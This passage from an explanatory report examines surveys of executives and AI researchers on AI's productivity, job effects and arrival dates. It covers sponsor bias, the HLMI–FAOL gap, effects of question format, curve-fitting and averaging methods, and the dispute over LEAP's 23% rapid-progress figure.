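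These figures are higher than the American one in the NBER table, where AI had raised sales per employee by 0.24% in three years. Even the lower, revenue-based figure is more than twice that, for a single year. Even when a survey asks for a number, the answer depends on what the respondent takes productivity to mean, and probably on whether "no effect" is an option, because that is an easy choice for someone who suspects a small gain but can't measure it.

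The two studies nearly agree on jobs. The finance chiefs expected AI to cut employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, and the American executives in the NBER study expected a fall of 1.2% over three years, or about 0.4% a year. But the two research teams describe the result differently. The Richmond Fed wrote of "little evidence" of near-term job losses from AI and said larger firms expected a shift from routine clerical work to skilled technical jobs. Yotzov and colleagues expressed a similar percentage as a loss of 1.75 million jobs. The next CFO Survey ran from 17 February to 5 March 2026 and drew 473 respondents, according to *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. CFO Brew (2026) reported that the survey again found rising investment in AI and little sign that AI was substantially reducing employment.

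### Sponsors, boards and distance from the work

Consultancies have a commercial interest in what their surveys show. KPMG displays its survey results on the same page as success stories from its AI clients. IBM, which sells AI systems, surveyed 2,000 chief executives with Oxford Economics for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), which also draws on conversations with IBM's clients. A sponsor can influence the results without altering any answers, by choosing whom to invite, which questions to ask, and which results to put in the press release.

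Discouraging results can also serve a survey's sponsor. KPMG published the 9% figure even though it was not good advertising, but Walsh attributed it to old processes and untidy data, which companies hire advisers such as KPMG to fix. Datarails, which sells financial-planning software, found that 96% of 270 finance leaders spent at least a tenth of their working day checking or correcting AI output, according to The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*. The burden was heavy among those whose data was scattered across separate systems, a finding that could help Datarails sell its software.

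Measuring how much sponsorship affects answers would take an experiment that put the same questions to similar executives under different sponsors' names. Comparing KPMG's results with the NBER study's can't isolate that effect, because the questions, companies and respondents' positions also differ. Central banks aren't entirely neutral sponsors either. Yotzov and colleagues write that American executives take part partly to maintain their relationship with the Federal Reserve, though it's hard to see why that would bias their answers about AI in either direction.

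Executives also answer to boards and investors. Deloitte's Steve Gallucci told Fortune (2025) that every finance chief had had to face the board with answers or a strategy on AI. In the Datarails survey, 76% said they were under high or very high pressure to put AI fully to work in finance. A chief executive who has just asked the board for a large AI budget would find it awkward to tell a pollster that she has no clear idea what it's for. In KPMG's worldwide survey, 66% said they were moving at the right pace or ahead of the curve on AI, and only about 5% said they were unsure or struggling, according to People Matters' *AI, cybersecurity and talent gaps dominate CEOs' business priorities in 2026*. This pressure should affect answers about confidence more than answers about headcount, because a headcount question leaves less room to feign confidence.

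Many executives also use AI very little themselves. Respondents in the NBER study averaged an hour and a half a week, and 28% didn't use it at work at all. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers their forecasts. Someone who has only used AI to draft emails may not know what the best systems can do, but may also never have had to find the mistakes in a long AI-written report. Other people in the same companies see things differently. Protiviti's *CEOs and CIOs Differ Sharply on AI Business Impact and Transformation Success* (2026) describes a significant gap between the views of chief executives and technology chiefs, and American employees who were asked the NBER questions expected AI to add jobs at their firms.

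### What executives do know

Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are still worth surveying because no technologist or professional forecaster knows how AI will affect every part of the economy. Thousands of executives in a representative sample, each answering for one firm, can together produce a forecast that no single expert could make.

There is some evidence that this works for ordinary business forecasts. Sales and employment growth reported by the American and British panels has followed the official statistics for about a decade. The record is weaker for individual firms, though still useful. Firms whose executives forecast 10 percentage points more growth than others did went on to grow by about 5 points more.

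Executives' short-term employment forecasts are also useful because they partly reflect hiring decisions that executives make themselves. If enough executives believe AI will let them manage with fewer junior staff, junior hiring will fall, at least for a while, even if the software turns out to be disappointing.

AI's effect is still harder to forecast than sales. A company can look up how many people it employed in 2025, but not how many it would have employed without AI, so an executive may never find out whether her answer was right. A three-year forecast also depends on systems that no one has used yet. Most executives had seen no effect over the past three years, but on average they expected a productivity gain over the next three about five times as large as the average gain over the past three. They can't have got that forecast from their own accounts. It may reflect better systems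 and projects that are about to produce results, or what vendors and newspapers have told them. Expectations are also changing quickly. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the job loss that British firms expected from AI over three years grew from 0.8% to 1.4%.

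## How much does the forecast date depend on the event described?

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for what looks like the same event. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked about every occupation instead gave a 50% chance by 2116.

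The first event is HLMI, and the survey calls the second full automation of labor (FAOL). The definitions differ very little:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What unaided machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| How well | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| What to ignore | Aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury | The same aspects of occupations |
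| What counts | Feasibility, not adoption | Feasibility, not adoption |
| Stated assumption | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |

An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones. If machines can do every task, they can do everything a surgeon or a shop assistant does, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or require very little further work. FAOL might even come slightly earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any job.

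The researchers' forecasts have been the other way round in every survey. The 2024 dates below are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier ones are from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

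Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 as the 2022 survey's HLMI date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that figure, which became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Grace also warned that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the headline forecast, since the FAOL dates in the 2016 survey had been much later.

The direction in which forecast dates move can also depend on the event. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier. Portfolio correctly describes the wait for HLMI as shrinking from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, but eight of those 27 years are elapsed time, so the date itself moved 19 years earlier.

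### The gap is already there in the raw answers

In 2023, 1,714 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups were probably much alike.

Nor did the analysts create the gap when they fitted curves to the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the numbers that respondents had typed in. Some of them had given a year for a stated probability and others a probability for a stated year, and the gap appears in both formats:

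| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The exact FAOL date is much less reliable than the gap. Respondents who gave probabilities answered for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median at 50 years was only 10%. The year in which one of these respondents would reach 50% therefore often comes from extending a fitted curve well past their answers. The curve also eventually approaches certainty, even for someone who thinks full automation will never happen. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method puts the 20% point for FAOL at 2051 and the 80% point at 2843. The 2843 date is not credible as a forecast, and the 2116 date is somewhat unreliable for the same reasons.

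### Why would occupations take longer than tasks?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several possible explanations, but their own data are evidence against two of them.

One is the assumption about disruption. AI Impacts told people answering about HLMI to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and did not tell the FAOL group to assume anything of the kind. A researcher who expected a war or a collapse in funding could therefore give a later date for FAOL without any inconsistency. But the disruption would have to be extraordinarily likely. Suppose it stops automation altogether, and that HLMI and FAOL are otherwise the same event. The chance of disruption $d$ that would explain the gap is then

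$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{average chance of FAOL}}{\text{average chance of HLMI}}$$

The average answers for ten years ahead were 6.0% and 18.3%, which makes $d$ about 67%. For twenty years ahead they were 12.3% and 34.7%, so $d$ is about 65%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, the researchers would have to think that science will probably break down within a decade and that the second decade adds no further danger. A disruption that only delayed progress would have to be even more likely. Some respondents may have had disruption in mind, but it can't account for most of the gap.

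Physical work is another possible explanation. Grace and colleagues suspect, from testing the questions, that some people include physical skill when they think about an occupation but not when they think about a task. If so, a delay in robotics would push back only the FAOL forecast. But the surveyed researchers did not expect robots to need very long to become capable of the physical work that AI Impacts asked about directly. The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports a forecast of a 50% chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, seven years sooner than the equivalent forecast for HLMI.

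The FAOL group also had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Healthcare includes surgeons, so physical skill plays some part in these answers. Computer scientists may also have named their own line of work because it came to mind first, or because they would like it to be true. Still, respondents don't seem to think robotics is what will hold up automation for another half-century, since electricians and plumbers should then have come up often.

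### Looking for the hardest job

Naming a job that would be among the last to be automated may have affected respondents' forecasts for FAOL. Before giving those forecasts, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to become automatable later than most. This exercise suits the question, because full automation requires every occupation to be automatable. Grace and colleagues describe no matching exercise for HLMI, where respondents could rely on a general impression of how fast AI was improving.

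The preprint's forecasts for 39 separate tasks suggest that respondents didn't look for the hardest task when they forecast HLMI. The latest of these forecasts, for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, reaches a 50% chance in 27 years, while HLMI reaches it in 24. Taken literally, machines will be able to do every task three years before they can do one of them. The comparison isn't perfect, since mostly different people answered about that task, and no human worker has solved most of these problems either. But two other tasks, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, come only two and five years before HLMI. People who had looked for the hardest task they could think of would probably have left a larger gap between these tasks and HLMI.

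If this explanation is right, respondents thought less carefully about the HLMI date than the FAOL date, so the gap is more a reason to question the HLMI answers than the FAOL answers, which people usually question. The FAOL group may have overcorrected, though, because spending a few minutes on the job that seems hardest to automate could make automating all jobs look harder than it is.

The word "task" may also suggest something narrow and well specified, such as summarizing a contract. A lawyer's occupation also includes working out what the client needs, noticing when a different contract should have been drafted, and taking responsibility for mistakes. Someone could expect that by the 2040s machines will manage anything that can be written down as an instruction, and still doubt that they could run a legal practice. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI to include all of this work, but respondents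 might have read the definition more narrowly.

The names of the milestones may also affect the forecasts. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a state of the economy in which nobody works, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. Both definitions included an instruction to think about feasibility, but Grace and colleagues say that some respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests that respondents may expect people to keep at least one job closed to machines, which would be enough to delay full adoption for a century or forever.

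When Adamczewski plotted the chance of FAOL that each respondent's curve gave for 2080 and for 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near one. The HLMI answers were spread more evenly. One would expect two clusters if some people were answering about what machines could do and others about what society would allow, but also if everyone read the question correctly and disagreed.

The published results can't separate the effect of the earlier occupation questions from the effect of the word "occupation" or of the name "full automation of labor", because everyone in the FAOL group got all three and no one in the HLMI group got any. AI Impacts could test the effect of the earlier questions fairly easily by giving a random half of the FAOL group only the final question.

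### Which date gets quoted?

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, but papers that cite the survey mostly give only one. Adamczewski checked the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but people who know the survey from other papers will usually have seen the earlier date, the one for HLMI.

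Adamczewski treats the two questions as wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He also replaces the average of the respondents' curves with the median, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He argues for a single forecast on practical grounds, since readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do and, if given two, will pick the one they like.

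That is a fair description of how people use surveys, but the 2073 date depends on giving the two wordings equal weight, and there is no particular reason to think the truth lies halfway between them. If the HLMI group answered carelessly, the later date is better. If the FAOL group answered about adoption, the earlier date is better for predicting what machines will be able to do. Adamczewski himself notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable, and an average can't recover a single view from someone who would have said 2047 to one wording and 2116 to the other.

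Two comparisons make the HLMI date seem more typical than the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. They also list other groups' judgment-based forecasts, which fall between 2031 and 2060. But progress within one research area is different from the automation of every job, and if the other groups also relied on a general impression of AI's progress, their agreement with the HLMI date doesn't show that it's right.

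### Other thresholds, other dates

Surveys about AGI add more definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding one for the eighth wave of its LEAP expert panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

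| | HLMI | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Excluded |
| Share of tasks | All | At least 90% in each occupation |
| Standard to beat | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human labor |
| What must exist | Nothing yet, if machines could do it | A product on sale |
| Who decides | The respondent | A majority of LEAP panelists |
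| Date | 2042 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in some respects, because it leaves out physical work, allows some failures, and can be expensive. It is harder in others, because a system that matched the average accountant would fall well short, and one that a laboratory had built but not released would not count. Nobody knows whether it is easier or harder overall, because that depends on how much the last tenth of the tasks matters compared with the step from ordinary workers to very good ones.

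A footnote to the same post gives a different threshold, which is outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a profession could take much longer than beating nine in ten. The 2050 date is therefore clearer when quoted with its threshold, and the fuller definition in the main text is the safer choice.

LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than the chance that it would exist. This gives the question a way to be settled, but the forecast date then includes any time the panel takes to agree. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2050.

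The same panel gave a much earlier date for a narrower event. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research organization METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. An eight-hour task is a full day's work for a programmer, and a newspaper could describe a machine that does it reliably as matching human professionals. The panel's date for AGI is 20 years later. The change of event accounts for nearly all of that gap, since the institute asked the same experts both questions in the same few weeks.

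Grace and colleagues also quote a median AGI date from Metaculus, a volunteer forecasting website. The median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", so readers need to know which question the 2031 date comes from before they can compare it with other forecasts. The eight-year drop in two years is more informative, provided both dates come from the same question.

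### A date with a condition attached

The 2050 in LEAP's result is easy to misquote for another reason. The institute asked for two things: the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert gave 80% for the probability and 2050 for the year. So 2050 is the halfway point only among the futures in which AGI arrives this century. The chance of AGI by 2050, with nothing assumed, is

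$$P(\text{by 2050}) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050} \mid \text{before 2100}) = 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The panel's answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and "experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050" is wrong. The institute also published the years for 25% and 75%, and the same multiplication works for them:

| Year | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance with nothing assumed |
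|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the year is about 2057 or 2058. Ignoring the condition makes the panel's forecast look seven or eight years earlier than it is.

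These figures are only approximate, because each is the product of two medians from separate sets of answers. Suppose three panel members put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each member's own two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of about 86%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%.

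The error disappears if the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest. If the last two members swapped their answers about timing, the middle member's own chance would be 80% × 50%, or 40%, which matches the figure from the medians. Real panelists probably come closer to this pattern, because optimism about AI would raise both answers. So 40% is a reasonable estimate, but the institute could get an exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

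One question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI than any definition of AGI does. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), a 24% chance of level 9 (a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture) and an 11% chance of level 10 (a change on the scale of the rise of humans).

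The experts saw about a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by 2040, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel would recognize AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians. The rest suggests that some panelists expect AI to transform society before it can do nearly all of a very good professional's desk work, or at least before most of their colleagues agree that it can.

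## Does asking for a year give a different answer from asking for a probability?

AI researchers expect human-level machines about twice as soon when asked for a year as when asked for a probability. This gap is easier to interpret than the one between HLMI and FAOL because both groups of respondents read the same definition.

Every timing question in the ESPAI comes in two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate the probability that the milestone will be feasible by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI). In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts randomly assigns half the respondents to each format, and each person gets the same format throughout the survey.

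In the 2023 survey, asking for a year produced an earlier forecast than asking for a probability. The fixed-years format asked how likely HLMI was by three dates, and the fixed-probabilities format asked when its probability would reach three levels. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers in either format, and respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups' forecasts should have been nearly the same. But Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040), and the fixed-years group's in 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight.

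The gap is just as clear in the median answers about HLMI, which Adamczewski lists as respondents typed them:

| Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | 10% chance in 10 years |
| 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance in 20 years |
| 90% chance in 50 years | 50% chance in 40 years |

People tend to give round numbers, so the exact doubling at 10% and at 50% is partly luck. Asking for a year also produced earlier dates when the question was about a single job. In the fixed-years group, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the group asked for a year, about 85% of people said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

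The two formats gave HLMI forecasts 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The difference between formats doesn't explain that movement, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys. Even the longer 2023 forecast, 34 years in the fixed-years format, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. If the formats differed by the same proportion in the 2024 survey, the HLMI date of 2042 that Portfolio reports would fall between about 2037 for fixed probabilities and about 2049 for fixed years.

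*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a slightly larger effect in a survey from late 2019. The survey went to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences used in the 2016 survey, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machines. The event was easier to reach than HLMI, since machines only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, but people in the fixed-probabilities format gave timelines 57% shorter than those in the fixed-years format. At that ratio, 34 years in the fixed-years format becomes about 15 in the fixed-probabilities format.

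Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a researcher's background predicted the date they gave. In a model with only demographic traits, people who had taken their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. When the model also included features of the survey, the question format was the only significant predictor. The team also matched 49 people to the answers they had given in the same format in 2016. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. That change was not statistically significant, and it is much smaller than the difference between formats.

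### Why the format might matter

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. The cause of the gap is also uncertain, though the raw answers are evidence against some obvious explanations.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A form that mentions 40 years may suggest that this is a reasonable timescale, and a researcher who would have thought of 20 years unprompted may spread her probability over the longer period. The other form mentions no years. But the fixed-years group didn't just spread its probability over the years it was shown, since its median chance of FAOL was only 10% even at 50 years. AI Impacts could test anchoring by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100.

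Respondents may also dislike probabilities near 0% or 100%. This would make the fixed-years answers too high for early dates and too low for late ones. The answers for late dates fit this explanation, but the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities for early dates than the other group did, putting a 10% chance of HLMI at ten years rather than five. Many respondents also gave extreme answers. At least 15% of those asked about HLMI within ten years answered 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople in 2073 answered 100%.

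The fixed-probabilities format works only for people who think the chance of HLMI will eventually reach 90%. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI will never be feasible. In the fixed-years format, she can keep all her answers at or below 60%. In the fixed-probabilities format, she has no true answer to the 90% question. She can enter a huge number, as some people did (the mean answer was about 457,000 years), or an ordinary one that makes her look more confident in HLMI than she is. If enough people enter an ordinary number, the fixed-probabilities forecast will be too early. This probably explains some of the gap between the formats at 90%. It explains the gap at 10% less well, because even a fairly doubtful researcher expects the chance to reach 10%.

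Perhaps "how many years until" leads people to imagine how something could happen, while "how likely is it" leads them to consider whether it will. That would shift answers in the direction the survey found, but it is a guess. As the predicted dates for the survey's 39 narrower tasks pass, analysts will be able to see which format was more accurate for those tasks. Until then, the 2047 date depends on weighting the two formats equally, which is a convention.

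### Fitting a curve to three answers

Half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so analysts can't pool their answers directly. Comparing surveys is also hard, because "in ten years" meant 2026 in the first survey and 2033 in the third. Fitting a curve of probability by year to each person's answers solves both problems, because analysts can then read off a probability for any year.

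The gamma distribution that AI Impacts uses has two adjustable numbers. The shape $k$ determines whether the probability starts to build at once or stays near zero for a while, and the scale $\theta$ stretches or squeezes the curve in time. The chance that the event has happened within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If a respondent's three answers give probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ at times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, a computer searches for the shape and scale that make the squared errors as small as possible:

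$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j - F(t_j)\bigr)^2$$

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is bad, the procedure tends to match two of the points and miss the third, which is always the one at 10% or 90%. In one of his examples, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced the chance that it would take longer from one in ten to one in several thousand. The procedure treats this as a modest error because 90% and 99.98% are only about ten percentage points apart.

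He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma with flexible curves of his own design that go through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but the main reason is probably that most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Averaging three people

The next step, averaging everyone's curves, matters much more. A small example with three people makes it easier to see why. Give each of them an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with a shape of 1. If a person's median is $m$ years, the chance that the event has happened within $t$ years is

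$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

Let the medians be 5, 20 and 100 years. The average of the three curves is

$$\bar F(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(2^{-t/5} + 2^{-t/20} + 2^{-t/100}\right)$$

and the forecasts work out as follows:

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 years | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
| Median of 20 years | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| Median of 100 years | 15 | 100 | 332 |
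| Average of the three curves | 1.8 | 18 | 175 |

The average forecast reaches 50% at about the same time as the middle person's forecast. It reaches 10% in under two years, while the middle person's takes three. When the average reaches 10%, the person with the shortest timeline accounts for about three-quarters of the total probability and the person with the longest for about 4%.

Suppose the person with the shortest timeline of the three cuts her median from five years to one. The averaged curve then reaches 10% in less than six months instead of nearly two years, while its 50% date moves only from 18 years to 15. If instead the person with the longest timeline raises their median from 100 years to 1,000, the 10% date barely moves. So early dates on an averaged curve depend heavily on the few people with the shortest timelines, and late dates depend on those with the longest.

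One such early date is the 2023 survey's forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which Grace and colleagues give in their abstract. The raw answers about FAOL show how much a minority of respondents can contribute to such an average. In the fixed-years group, the mean chance of FAOL within ten years was 6.0%, although at least half the respondents answered 0%. Roughly another 35% answered 10% or less, so they contributed at most 3.5 percentage points to the mean. The remaining 15% must have contributed at least 2.5 points, or about two-fifths of the total.

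A reader who can't tell which of three people knows best might still reasonably give each a one-in-three chance of being right, and the averaged curve is then the correct forecast for that reader. But it doesn't describe a typical researcher, and it combines each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts to each.

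### Other ways to combine the answers

In the reanalysis that AI Impacts announced in December 2024, Adamczewski tried taking the median of the curves at each date instead of the mean. In the example with three people, the median is the middle person's curve, which reaches 10% later than the mean does and 90% much sooner. He found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. The median starts below the mean, later rises above it, and always implies less uncertainty about timing.

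| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's reconstruction puts the FAOL figure at 2110, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116.) The pooled forecast reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI forecast, even though half its weight comes from people who answered about FAOL and gave far later dates. This happens because the median doesn't depend on how late the latest answers are. The narrow range from 2048 to 2103 could therefore make readers think that researchers agree, when a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the responses on his graph for this reason. Earlier graphs showed a much thinner band, which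 represented only the error from surveying a limited number of people.

Statisticians sometimes recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. Suppose two people answer 1% and 10%, and the lower answer then drops to 0.1%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero. When he capped the extreme answers to get around this, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody had gone below 10% or above 90%, which discards a lot of information from a survey that asks for dates at 10% and 90%.

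Zhang and colleagues also fitted gamma curves, but then drew a single curve using the median shape and median scale across all respondents. They had planned to average probabilities, as the 2016 survey team did, but switched because of evidence that the new method forecasts better and is less sensitive to outliers. Applied to the 2016 answers, it gives a 50% date of 2058 instead of the published 2061. In their own 2019 data, the two methods also gave similar 50% dates, but the new method produced a steeper curve. They attributed part of the steepness to the gamma curve itself, which has to reach 100% eventually.

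The choice of method therefore makes little difference to the 50% date for a single question, but much more to the dates on either side. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as 20% and 80%, so that readers see a range. He also finds it odd that researchers keep HLMI and FAOL apart because the wording affects the answers, yet merge the two formats in their headline dates even though the format affects the answers too. Merging the formats has a fair defense, since both ask about exactly the same event, whereas tasks and occupations might be different things. But a reader who sees only 2047 cannot know that it lies between 2040 and 2057.

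### The 23% chance of rapid progress

A dispute over LEAP shows that even a forecast given as a percentage can be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

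A share of people and a probability are different things, as the pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The share she should expect is

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

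The calculation also works in reverse, from an expert's answer to the expert's own probability. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Another expert might expect 60% of the panel to recognize rapid progress if it happened and nobody to choose it otherwise. To answer 23%, he would have to give rapid progress a 38% chance.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, so the expert in the example should answer 36%, the average of the possible outcomes. If the error were not squared, she should answer 20%, the share she expects in the likelier future.

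Few panelists probably worked all this out. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it description, with no reminder at the end of what they had to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others just gave their own probability of rapid progress. If nearly everyone did that, the report's original wording was about right by accident. But nobody knows how many did, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

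Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with spotting the error, also objects to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, although forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Calling this scenario "slow" may have raised panelists' idea of normal progress. The question asked only for the best match, so a panelist who expected less could still choose "slow", but that wouldn't undo any influence the description had on other panelists.

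The institute corrected its report after discussions with titotal. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Its researchers still defended the question. They want to score the panel's accuracy, and they can check a forecast of the panel's own verdict even if people disagree by 2030 about which scenario came true.

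Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question separates an expert's own stubbornness from the judgment of the group. He imagined an expert called Bob who will say progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his colleagues will say could still be useful, and researchers can reward him if he gets it right. In reply, titotal argued that one number can't separate the two. An expert who is sure the panel will judge correctly and an expert who thinks it will answer at random can both give 50% while holding completely different beliefs about AI.

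Karger complained that critics were overemphasizing one question, since the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report, but notes that only a handful of its 18 questions were about general AI progress, and that people were especially likely to quote this one. The suggested remedy is to ask experts directly for their probability of each scenario, then add a question about the panel that the institute can score. The answers to the institute's 2026 question on AGI are at least probabilities, though they still depend on how much each expert trusts the rest of the panel.

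## Do the groups really disagree, or do different people choose to answer?

On the same survey questions, AI experts and superforecasters mostly give similar forecasts, and both expect faster progress than the public does. It is harder to tell whether researchers at the leading AI companies disagree with those at universities, partly because industry researchers answer surveys less often than academics do.

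### Experts, superforecasters and the public

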